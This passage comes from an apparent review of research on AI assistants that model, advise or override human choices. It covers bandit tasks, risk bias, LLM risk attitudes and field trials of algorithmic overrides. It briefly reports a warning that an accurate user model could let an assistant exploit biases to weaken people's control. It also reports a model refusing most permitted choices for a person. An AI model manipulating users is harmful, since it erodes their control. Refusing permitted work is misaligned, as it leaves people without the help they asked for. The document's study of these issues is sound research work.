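Treating a learner as informed but noisy did harm in four cases out of five, and assuming the wrong learning strategy did harm in 11 out of 20. The person who explored on one round in ten gained only from the assistant trained for them. Every assistant made the Gittins player worse off, because there was almost nothing left to improve. The assistant trained on greedy players was the safest guess, since it helped players using any of the four weaker strategies. An assistant that doesn't know how its user learns could reasonably start by assuming greedy play, but it should defer to a user who already plays well.

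The researchers also tried two other ways of sharing control. In one, the person and the assistant took turns. In the other, the assistant decided each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. A successful assistant in this second version first pulled the arms about equally so that the person could see the rewards from each. It then watched the person choose for a while, and for the remaining rounds it pulled the arm they seemed to favour. An assistant that assumed the person already knew the rewards skipped the first stage. Win-stay, lose-shift was less useful in both versions because the person's own pulls took effect, including each unnecessary shift.

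*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to remote control. A person operating an unfamiliar robot learns how it responds by watching it, and the robot plans its movements partly to improve that understanding.

### Reading a learner whose strategy is unknown

All the successful assistants above knew the person's strategy, at least roughly. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) shows that the player's exploration also matters, because the more a player explores, the easier it is to estimate the payoffs from their choices. Good players soon stop choosing bad arms, so they leave little evidence of how bad those arms are.

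Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the player's exact strategy. They assume only that it belongs to a broad family of strategies that pick arms at random, with probabilities that depend on the estimated payoffs and the uncertainty about them. They try to recover the player's current beliefs about the payoff gaps between arms rather than the true payoffs.

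Suppose a player is choosing between two machines, and their uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 10 cents. In one version of Petriconi and colleagues' model, a player who picks the first machine 70% of the time believes it is about 10.5 cents better, and one who picks it 99% of the time believes it is about 46.5 cents better. If the observer's estimate of the choice probability is half a percentage point too high, the estimated difference between the machines is off by 0.3 cents in the first case and 5 cents in the second. Once a player has almost settled on one machine, many different beliefs would produce nearly the same choices, so Petriconi and colleagues use only rounds in which the player is still exploring. They tested the method on simulated data. The observer still needs a good estimate of the player's choice probabilities, which is hard to get from a person who makes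 each choice only once.

An assistant estimating how strongly someone prefers an arm should therefore give the most weight to their early choices, which are also the ones it is most likely to mistake for slips.

### Undoing a bias about risk

The learners in the 2019 simulations had no bias about risk. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person with a risk bias taken from prospect theory. The person tries to earn as much as possible but distorts the sizes and frequencies of past payoffs before comparing the arms. The bias is strong. With the same parameters, someone would value a 50% chance of winning $80 at only $10, compared with about $30 for the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

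Koller and colleagues also let the assistant see more. After each pull it sees which class of reward came up, as if the machine paid out coloured tokens, but it doesn't know what a token of each colour is worth. In every round, it works through these steps:

1. It counts how often each arm has paid each class of reward, as of each earlier round.
2. It distorts these frequencies in the way the person would.
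3. It searches for the token values that best explain the person's earlier requests.
4. It removes the person's distortion of payoff sizes from those values.
5. It pulls the arm with the highest average payoff, using the true frequencies.

Suppose one machine always pays a blue token, and another pays either a gold token or nothing. The person asks for the second machine only when gold has come up on more than 80% of its pulls. An assistant that assumed the person was unbiased would conclude that gold is worth 1.25 times as much as blue. If gold then came up on half the pulls, the assistant would agree with the person that the blue machine was better.

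An assistant that knows the bias draws a different conclusion. With these parameters, the person gives an 80% chance a weight of about 0.50 and values a token at the square root of its worth. The assistant can therefore infer that a gold token is worth about four times as much as a blue one, so a machine that pays gold half the time is worth about two blue tokens a pull. The assistant should pull that machine even though the person keeps asking for the other.

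The simulations used two pairs of arms. The riskier arm had the higher average reward in one pair, and the safer arm did in the other. Each game lasted 300 rounds, and Koller and colleagues averaged the total return over 300 trials. They compared the biased person alone, the same person with the assistant, and an unbiased version of the same bandit algorithm.

| | Unbiased algorithm | Biased person alone | Biased person with assistant |
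|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier arm pays more | 100.4 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Safer arm pays more | 155.9 | 161.4 | 159.2 |

When the risky arm was better, the assistant recovered only about 12% of the return the person lost to bias. The gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.058), although the published averages and spreads suggest a p-value nearer 0.03, so the gain's small size is a more serious problem than its significance. When the safe arm was better, the correction lowered the person's return by 2.2 points, about as much as the assistant had added when the risky arm was better. Someone equally likely to face either pair of arms would have gained about nothing on average.

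Part of the explanation is that the assistant corrects the person's valuations but not the way they explore. Koller and colleagues name this as a remaining source of error. They also say it is unclear how an assistant could keep the benefits of caution where it helps.

These conditions favoured the assistant. It knew the simulated people's bias parameters exactly, whereas estimates for real people are noisy and can change between sessions. The simulated people also wanted only the highest total, so any caution was a mistake by definition. With a real person, the fourth step might remove a genuine preference for avoiding risk.

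### Tests with real people

Chan writes in a review that the 2019 paper would have been much stronger with even a simple test on real people, and that human learning is hard to model explicitly. Experiments with people, both before and after the paper, have tested parts of the idea under easier conditions. The assistant saw at least some of the payoffs, and it gave advice or made its own share of the decisions instead of replacing the person's choice.

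*Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to this setting, with a game in which a person and a robot make burgers together. The person decided whether the patty or the cheese went on first, and the robot decided whether tomato or lettuce came next. Both chose at the same time, and each combination had a fixed chance of satisfying the customer. The robot's sensor missed half of the satisfied customers, so the person had better information.

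Each of the 58 participants made 20 burgers with each of two robots. One used a standard bandit algorithm, as if it controlled the whole burger. The other predicted the person's next move from their last two and chose its own layer to match. Regret averaged 3.6 with the first robot and 2.7 with the second, and the number of satisfied customers rose from 12.7 to 13.5 out of 20. The first robot often kept trying to test one combination while the person kept trying for another, so they made neither. Both robots had already made 20 burgers with a simulated partner, so the experiment provides little evidence about the earliest rounds. Still, a very crude prediction of the person's next move was enough to help, even without a model of how the person learned.

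A machine that only gives advice has to learn how its advice affects the person's decisions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* that this can be slow if either side has private information or cannot follow the other's reasoning. In the worst case, regret grows with the square root of the number of ways the machine could give advice, so going from 100 ways to 10,000 multiplies regret by 10. If the two could share everything, the upper bound on regret would rise by a factor of only about 1.4.

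*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested advice on 52 people who played six slot machines for 30 pulls. Players first named a machine, then saw the agent's suggestion, and then chose freely. Without advice, people had an average regret of 23. The best agent, which explored less as the end approached, had a regret of 22 on its own. People advised by this agent did better than either did alone. They also beat people advised by a standard algorithm by 6 points, although the two algorithms differed by only 1 point on their own.

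People switched to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game. The advice mostly affected their later choices. Without help, they took 5.4 pulls on average to choose a machine that the best agent would have suggested, compared with fewer than 2 with its help. Measuring the assistant's influence by how often people accepted a suggestion would therefore miss most of it. Pandya and colleagues also found that many players scored best with an agent that explored as they did, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers sorted players into groups by hand after seeing the data.

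A larger experiment did not find that similarity makes people more willing to take advice. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) had 600 people choose among ten boxes over tasks of 70 trials. People without advice earned 58.9 points on average. Those advised by an algorithm earned 60.4 if it explored little, 60.8 if it was balanced, and 60.0 if it was highly exploratory, though this last improvement was not significant. In simulations, the algorithms earned 61 to 62 points on their own, so people with advice did not do better than the algorithms alone.

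People's choices matched the first two algorithms on 57 and 54 of the 70 trials, but matched the exploratory one on only 35. Bao and colleagues suggest that people read steady advice as a sign of expertise. In the theory, the assistant often helps most by making someone try an arm they have given up on, but people seem least willing to take that kind of advice. An assistant that only corrects may therefore be unable to help in this way, and one that overrides would be doing something its user had probably just declined.

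A language model may also be a poor source of advice about exploring. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model on bandits with two arms. When both arms won 25% of the time and the settings allowed little randomness, the models chose the same arm on at least 80% of trials in 90% to 97% of games. They switched after a loss less than 10% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken these, and no humans took part in the experiment, but an adviser that behaved this way would add to the lock-in that an assistant is supposed to prevent.

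Straitouri and colleagues used a bandit algorithm for a different purpose, to decide how wide a margin of choice to leave players in their wildfire game. They treated each possible margin as an arm, assumed that similar margins would give similar results, and let the algorithm find the best one from the scores of real players. This method does not need a model of how people learn, but it needs many players, and it finds the best margin for the group, which may not suit a particular person.

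## Assistants that predict or adopt a person's attitude to risk

The assistants in the bandit studies modelled a person to improve on that person's choices. An assistant can also use such a model to predict what the person will do and plan around it, or to choose as the person would when it acts in their place.

### Three uses for one model

A person with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters has to choose between the sure $35 and the even chance of $80. An assistant that knows these parameters calculates that the gamble is worth $29.90 to them. With a choice noise of $5, it predicts that they will take the $35 about 73% of the time.

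An assistant that only predicts leaves the choice to the person and uses the prediction to plan its own work. Suppose the assistant has to prepare one option before the person decides. Laying out the cash takes one minute, and laying out the equipment for the gamble takes five. If the assistant guesses wrong, the person waits while it prepares the other option. The average wait is 0.27 × 5 = 1.35 minutes if it lays out the cash and 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 minutes if it lays out the gamble. The assistant should therefore prepare the gamble, even though the person will probably take the $35.

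An assistant that chooses in the person's place, and tries to choose as they would, takes the $35.

An assistant that tries to serve the person better must first decide whether they are making a mistake when they give an even chance a weight of 0.42. If they are, the gamble is worth about $36.40 to them and the assistant should choose it. If the weight reflects a preference, the assistant should take the $35.

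Each use also requires different knowledge. A forecast only has to be accurate, so the model can leave slips, biases and tastes mixed together. An assistant that copies someone's choices should leave out their slips, but it can do so without separating their biases from their tastes. An assistant that tries to improve on those choices does have to separate the two, which it cannot do from choices alone.

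*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that act with little supervision. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to get good results, so its developers should set or limit its attitude to risk accordingly. Which of these suits a person depends partly on why they are cautious. Suppose a financial adviser makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's savings, and it pays off. If the client was cautious only to make sure of having enough money, they have lost nothing. If they mind the risk itself, they have lost something even though the bet succeeded.

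### Robots that expect people to be cautious

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) used prospect theory only to predict people's choices. It compared robots that modelled their human partners as noisily rational with robots that modelled them using cumulative prospect theory plus choice noise. A noisily rational model can never predict that most people will choose the option with the lower average reward, because the most it can predict is an even split.

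In the driving study, 30 people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. If they ran a red light, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine. The chance that the light would turn red was 5% in some versions and 95% in others. The versions also differed in how much information people got about the odds and whether they had to decide within eight seconds.

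Most people stopped in every version. Stopping was the better choice when the light nearly always turned red, and the two models fitted that behaviour equally well. When the light rarely turned red, accelerating had the higher average reward, and only the prospect-theory model could account for the stopping. People's caution had limits, since they chose the better option 93% of the time when its average reward was much higher. The prediction would matter to a self-driving car waiting to turn across the other driver's path, because wrongly expecting the driver to stop could cause a collision.

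The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Kwon and colleagues first showed 50 people online videos of five attempts at each tower, then asked which they would build. Most chose the stable tower, and again only the prospect-theory model could fit their answers.

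Ten people then practised ten times in the laboratory and built one tower with each robot. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot that assumed noisy rationality reached for a cup that suited the unstable tower, so it got in their way and had to replan its movement. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated that robot more efficient, although their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

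The comparison of how well the models fit is weaker evidence than the laboratory result, because Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same answers they had fitted it to, and the prospect-theory model has more parameters to adjust. The theory's standard parameters would not have predicted that people would choose the stable tower. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a 20% chance of 105 points is worth about 22.8 points, more than the sure 20. The robot succeeded because its parameters came from people doing this task. They had learned the odds from videos or practice, and people who learn odds from experience tend to give unlikely wins too little weight, which may explain the participants' caution.

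The robot did not need to determine whether that caution was a mistake. It moved out of the way and let people build the tower they wanted. Persuading them to switch would have gained them one point on average.

Later work relaxes the assumption that the robot can fit its partner's bias in advance. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) simulated an agent that models a partner whose risk bias it does not know. The pair coordinated better than when the agent assumed its partner was rational. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with inferring what people want rather than predicting their choices. Its robot moves among people, where collisions are rare but serious, and learns from their preferences between uncertain outcomes. In preliminary experiments with risk-sensitive users, a learner that assumed prospect theory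 had much lower regret than one that assumed expected utility.

Under Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, people give a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%. A robot that assumes such a person weights probabilities accurately would conclude that they consider a collision about four times as bad as they do. But if the extra weight is part of what the person wants, a robot that corrects for it will pass closer to them than they would like.

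### Advising someone whose bias is unknown

The adviser designed by De Peuter and Kaski has a harder task. At the start it knows neither the person's goals nor their biases, and it has to learn both during a single task while it is already helping. It repeats four steps:

1. It keeps a large set of possible people, each with particular goals and a particular bias, and gives each a weight for how well they would explain the person's behaviour so far.
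2. It draws one of these possible people at random, according to the weights, and simulates how they would respond to a series of suggestions and what would follow. It does this many times with different draws.
3. It makes the suggestion with the best average result over the rest of the task.
4. The person follows the suggestion or does something else. The adviser then raises the weights of the possible people who were likely to respond that way.

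The simulations include the adviser's own future learning, so a suggestion can be worth making for what the adviser learns from the answer. The adviser learns nothing from a suggestion that everyone would accept. But if someone who has just chosen the $35 accepts a suggestion to take the gamble, square-root utility becomes much less likely.

An adviser needs to know a person's bias because it determines which good advice the person will reject. In one simulated task, people planned a day trip by choosing among 100 places to visit. About half of them had an anchoring bias and refused to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. After 11 interactions, an adviser that inferred whether a person had this bias did better than advisers that assumed everybody or nobody had it. After 18 interactions, people with the adviser had better trips than people whose assistant learned their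 goals and then planned for them.

The other task was to manage stocks of three products for 50 rounds. The simulated managers consistently expected too much or too little demand. The table shows the average total reward.

| Help given to the manager | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Assistant acts, but hands back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Assistant watches for ten rounds, then takes over | 165.6 |
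| Assistant advises and can also act | 175.0 |
| Assistant only advises | 185.5 |
| Assistant acts, knowing the manager's goals exactly | 187.6 |

Advice alone closed about 97% of the gap between an unaided manager and an assistant that knew the goals exactly. It also took the most effort, because the manager made all 50 decisions. When the manager made only 19 to 49 of them, the assistant that could also act did best. That assistant was also better at planning trips, partly because it could add a place that an anchored person would have refused. Adding such a place amounts to an override, and De Peuter and Kaski note that the person can then no longer stop a bad change.

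De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of their adviser's success to the person's power to ignore its advice. An assistant that misreads someone's goals and acts on them does damage, but a person can ignore bad advice. That protection fails if a bias makes the person accept bad suggestions, and De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with a very accurate model of a person could exploit their biases to weaken their control. The simulated people in the study behaved as the adviser's model assumed, apart from small errors in the model of their goals, so the results are an upper estimate of how well the method would work for real people.

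Some apparent biases are failures of memory. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts sensibly on what they remember but forgets some of what they have seen. In maze simulations, its method needed fewer than 100 steps to estimate how fast the person forgets. An assistant can then offer a reminder when that is enough, and recommend an action only when the person's memory is very poor. A reminder corrects the person's false belief without changing their goals or attitude to risk.

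### Learning from choices or from instructions

An assistant that acts in someone's place needs some information about what they would choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their attitude to risk better by choosing or by describing it. Their 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices in view, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Finally, they made their own choices from 13 new pairs. Any of the agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

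For each person, one Claude Opus 4.5 agent received the 13 earlier choices and another received the written instructions. The table shows how often various agents and models matched each person's later choices.

| Information about the person | Match |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |
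| All 13 earlier choices, with a simple expected-utility model instead of an agent | 75% |

An agent that knew the person's earlier choices predicted new ones nine percentage points more accurately than an agent that knew nothing about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with written instructions, as long as they came from the difficult pairs or the pairs designed to reveal Allais patterns. Two easy choices, where nearly everyone agrees, gave only 68% accuracy. The agent did no better than an expected-utility model with one parameter for risk aversion and one for noise, so the advantage of using choices does not depend on a language model.

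A perfect match is impossible if people's choices are partly random. Even an assistant that knew everything about the person in the $35 example would predict that choice correctly only 73% of the time. The experiment did not measure how consistent its participants were, so 74% could be close to the highest possible match or well below it.

People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while the ones the AI wrote averaged 1,546 and matched people's later choices almost as well as their earlier choices did. Ellis and Huang conclude that people's preferences can be put into words but that people find this hard. The difficulty was greater for participants who showed more of the four possible Allais-type reversals. Each reversal lowered the match by about 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about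 equally well.

The agent with choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants could not reliably tell which agent was better for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better agent to act for them, not significantly more than half. Most picked the agent they believed was better, but they overestimated the difference or were wrong about which agent was better. An assistant therefore should not rely on its user to say which source of information to trust. When an agent had both sources and they pointed to different lotteries, its decision also depended on the model. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

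An agent that closely matches a person's choices may still serve them badly, because it also copies their biases. If the person misjudges an even chance, an agent that takes the $35 for them counts as a match but costs them about $1.40. An agent that reproduces both choices in an Allais reversal gets a perfect score, although many people change one of those choices when shown that they conflict. Instructions give people more room to express what they think they ought to do. Someone might write "take the higher average" and then choose the safe lottery. The agent with instructions would lose a point, and the experiment cannot show whether the instruction or the choice better reflected what the person wanted.

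Copying can also work against a goal the person holds just as firmly. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, an investor prefers safe options for each short-term decision but also worries about having enough money at retirement. Safe investments usually grow more slowly, so an agent that copied every short-term choice could leave the investor with too little to retire on.

### The assistant's own attitude to risk

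An assistant built on a language model has its own biases, which affect what it recommends when it has little information about its user. The theory of overriding usually assumes that only the person is biased.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people the same three tasks: flying a drone, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing. In each trial, participants made decisions and rated the danger from 0 to 100, giving the rating after the flight in the drone task. The ratings let the researchers compare decisions at the same level of perceived danger, so they could distinguish models that misread the risk from models that accepted it. Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most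 cautious with patients and money. The models covered a much narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did, so an unusually bold or cautious user is likely to be far from any model's default.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured nine models' certainty equivalents for a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, meaning the sure number of tokens each model valued as much as the gamble. The tokens had no stated use, and each model chose for itself, for a person or for another AI. A certainty equivalent of about 9.5 is risk-neutral, because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens. The last column scales each model's certainty equivalent when choosing for a person up to a gamble that pays $40 on average, and compares the result with the $35.

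| Model | For itself | For a person | Implied choice for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | The gamble ($38) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | The gamble ($36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | The $35 ($32) |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | The $35 ($31) |

Two people with identical tastes could therefore get opposite decisions from different assistants. Small changes can also affect the decision. When each token was worth $10 to the person, Gemini's score fell to about 8.4, which would shift its choice towards the $35. Four of the nine models did not meaningfully distinguish between recipients in the basic test.

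Several newer models are more stable than their predecessors because they calculate the average payoff and act on it whatever the setting. Older models usually calculated it correctly too, but more often chose against it because of details in the scenario. Claude Opus 5 still does this. In one scenario, a fund manager had to invest teachers' pensions for either a certain 6% return or an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 noted that the gamble had the higher average but chose the 6%, reasoning that retirees could not absorb a shortfall. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to make 69% of the token choices for a person, so Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

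A test with small sums may not reveal how a model will behave with large ones. As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash applied to a gamble grew from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to a discount of about 8%.

An assistant that judges a user's choices by its own valuations can mistake a difference in attitude to risk for an error. If a risk-neutral user takes the gamble, an assistant that values it at $32 would switch them to the $35 and cost them $5. A risk-neutral assistant would make the opposite mistake with a user whose utility is the square root of money, and switching that user from the $35 to the gamble would cost them $15. Risk neutrality is therefore not a safe default, and when the assistant estimates the chance that a user's choice was a mistake, it has to account for the chance that it has misjudged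 the user's attitude to risk.

Similar problems arise in bandit tasks. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025, which almost always began with the first option in the prompt. When the models' choices were fitted to the standard learning model, they showed low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.22 when the two arms were equally good, and almost no choice noise. An early win on the first arm therefore often led the models to keep choosing it. When one arm was better, the same habits helped, and at the least random settings the models chose that arm at least 95% of the time. Raising the randomness setting mostly made their choices more erratic, and one model also gave invalid answers. It did not lead the models to try the neglected arm when doing so was most useful.

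*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports the same pattern when language-model agents chose which of two other agents to give work to. Over 50 rounds, they usually settled on one within the first few and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. A standard bandit algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty tried both and then mostly used the better one.

An assistant with these habits would be badly suited to a person who is still learning, because it could override the exploration that would have shown both the person and the assistant which machine was better. A designer can avoid this by letting a bandit algorithm decide which machine to pull and using the language model only to talk to the person.

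## What happens when algorithms overrule people

Applying the simple override threshold requires the probability that the person's choice was a mistake, and records of earlier decisions are one source for it. Courts, retailers and sports bodies hold thousands of such records, and some retailers and sports bodies have let algorithms block or reverse people's decisions. Unlike a choice between gambles, these decisions usually have a result that shows who was right.

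### Outcomes missing from the records

Records show what happened after a person's decision, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. If a judge sets bail and the arrestee stays in jail, nobody learns whether the arrestee would have returned to court after release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found a way to compare people and algorithms, and applied it to their own experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either demands cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers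 randomly chose which of 1,891 cases came with a recommendation for the judge. When judges did not see the recommendation, their decisions differed from it in about 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. In most disagreements, the algorithm was harsher than the judge.

The study counts it as a mistake to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or to give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

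Because the researchers assigned cases at random, the share of arrestees who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. Suppose the judge correctly gives signature bonds to 60 of every 100 people without the recommendation and to 62 with it. The group with the recommendation must then have two fewer unnecessary bails per 100. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the groups without knowing the total number of unnecessary bails in either.

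The algorithm never decided alone in the experiment, so the data give only a range for how its decisions would compare with the judge's. Suppose the two disagree in 100 cases about as often as they did in Dane County. In 21 of the cases, the judge accepts a signature bond and the algorithm recommends bail. The record shows whether these people returned to court. If 6 did not, the judge was wrong about those 6 and the algorithm would have been wrong about the other 15, so it makes 9 more mistakes. In another 9 cases, the judge demands bail and the algorithm recommends a signature bond. If all 9 people would have returned on a signature bond, the algorithm and the judge make the same number of mistakes overall. If none would have, the algorithm makes 18 more.

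Ben-Michael and colleagues use such ranges to work out when to follow an algorithm. The cautious rule is to follow it only for kinds of cases where it makes fewer mistakes than the person even at the unfavourable end of the range, and otherwise to leave the decision to the person. The algorithm in the example does not meet this test. If 18 of the 21 people had missed court, it would have made at least 6 fewer mistakes than the judge however the 9 unknown cases turned out, and so would have met it.

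In Dane County, showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not change the rate of mistakes. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, and the gap was statistically significant for missed court dates and violent crime. It was especially likely to recommend bail for people who would have committed no crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though that result dates from 2024 and newer models are much stronger.

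These results depend on how much each kind of mistake counts. If an unnecessary bail is half as bad as a missed court date, the range of extra mistakes in the example becomes −3 to 10.5 instead of 0 to 18, so the algorithm might be better. The study also evaluates each decision only by what the person would do on a signature bond. Setting bail for someone who would miss court either way therefore counts as correct, even though it achieves nothing.

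Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, give a similar rule for a person who is deciding whether to invest in a project and does not know how accurate an AI's forecasts are. The rule uses the lowest and highest chances of success consistent with what the person knows. It overrules a decision not to invest only if the lowest chance justifies the cost, and a decision to invest only if the highest chance does not. Byun and Wilder prove that following this rule never lowers the person's expected utility.

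For the rule to have any room to overrule, the person and the AI must not share too many errors. The condition is

worst-case shared error < (least possible link between the AI's forecast and the truth) × (share of the person's forecast that is noise)

The shared error and the link are both covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. A forecaster whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth has a noise share of 0.75. With a correlation of 0.9, the share is 0.19, so the better forecaster can tolerate only about a quarter as much shared error.

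Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried several prompts meant to make the models reason differently from people, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative. In that case, cautiously combining the two forecasts cut the squared error by about 6%.

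### When to assist and when to replace

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) also starts from what the two sides have in common, but looks at shared information instead of shared errors. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If the two rely on separate evidence and both raise an alarm, it is 83%. But if the AI reacts to the same features of the same scan as the doctor, its alarm adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will then be far too confident. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

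Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Let P be the amount of information the person has, A the amount the AI has, and B what everyone knows beforehand. The expected errors, measured as squared distance from the truth, are

person alone = 1 / (B + P)
AI alone = 1 / (B + A)
person with AI advice = 1 / T + 2 × overlap × A / T², where T = B + P + A

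The second term in the last line is the cost of overlap, and it includes the effect of counting the same evidence twice. If B and P are both 1, the best arrangement depends on A as follows:

| Overlap | Person decides without advice | Person decides with advice | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | A below 1.55 | A above 1.55 |
| Two thirds | A below 0.67 | A from 0.67 to 1.11 | A above 1.11 |
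| 85% | A below 1 | Never | A above 1 |

When overlap is below one half, advice is always better than no advice. Above one half, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because it repeats what they already know and they take the repetition as confirmation. When overlap is very high, advice is never the best option, and the AI should take over as soon as it has more information than the person.

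In this model, replacing people with an AI is best only when they misuse its advice, because someone who combined the evidence perfectly would always gain from it. An AI would need to be more capable before it should take over if people were trained to recognise what is new in its advice, or if the AI concentrated on what they are likely to have missed. Amin and colleagues also show that overlap stays about the same as an AI improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same kinds of sources. They have not yet measured overlap in real settings, so the table does not show whether radiologists or judges belong in its top or bottom row.

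### Blocking price changes at an online retailer

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, directly tested overriding at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a deeper discount. Their changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

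Managers' changes to the algorithm's discounts could well help, because managers notice fashion trends that never reach the algorithm's data. But they could well hurt too, because each manager sets one discount for all countries, whereas the algorithm adjusts to each market, and some managers distrust the algorithm.

The company's forecasting tools predicted each product's profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's. Huelden and colleagues ranked the managers' changes by the difference between the two predictions. Their first experiment covered the bottom half of this ranking and ran for 15 days on about 33,000 products in 12 countries. The system blocked the managers' changes for a random set of products and let the rest through. The second experiment covered the whole ranking and ran for 13 days on about 650,000 products in eight countries. It blocked all the managers' changes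 to products in its treatment group.

The table shows the effect of blocking on the products whose prices managers wanted to change.

| Changes blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, bottom half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −12.7% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, bottom half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +10.5% (not significant) |
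| Second experiment, top half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32.1% |

The 237% is large partly because the baseline profit was small. When Huelden and colleagues split the first experiment's products into two groups by predicted quality, one group's losses under the managers' prices offset much of the other's profit.

An override rule based on the average effect would not have blocked the managers. A rule based on the ranking does better because it blocks only the changes with the worst forecasts. The evidence is stronger for keeping the good changes, since blocking them cost about a third of the profit on those products. Blocking the bad ones produced a large gain in the first experiment but a small, uncertain one in the second, which Huelden and colleagues attribute to the smaller sample. Two weeks may also be too short to show the cost of stock left unsold at the higher price.

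The algorithm's own forecast was therefore a useful guide to when people should overrule the algorithm. Huelden and colleagues suggest this is because managers can exceed the limits on how far the algorithm may move a price in one week, which the company sets to protect against bad forecasts. If the forecast also favours a manager's change, two partly independent sources support it.

The managers in the first experiment did not know that the system was blocking some of their changes, so they had no reason to choose differently. But an assistant could rarely keep its overrides secret for long.

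### Line calls in tennis

Hawk-Eye, a camera system, reconstructs where a tennis ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye's result shown on a stadium screen, so officials knew the system might reverse their calls. At some earlier tournaments, Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions but players could not challenge calls.

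Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, used both sets of records to compare officials' calls, before any reversal, in matches with and without review. Their data cover 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them without review. The figures here come from the November 2026 version, whose estimates differ from those in earlier drafts.

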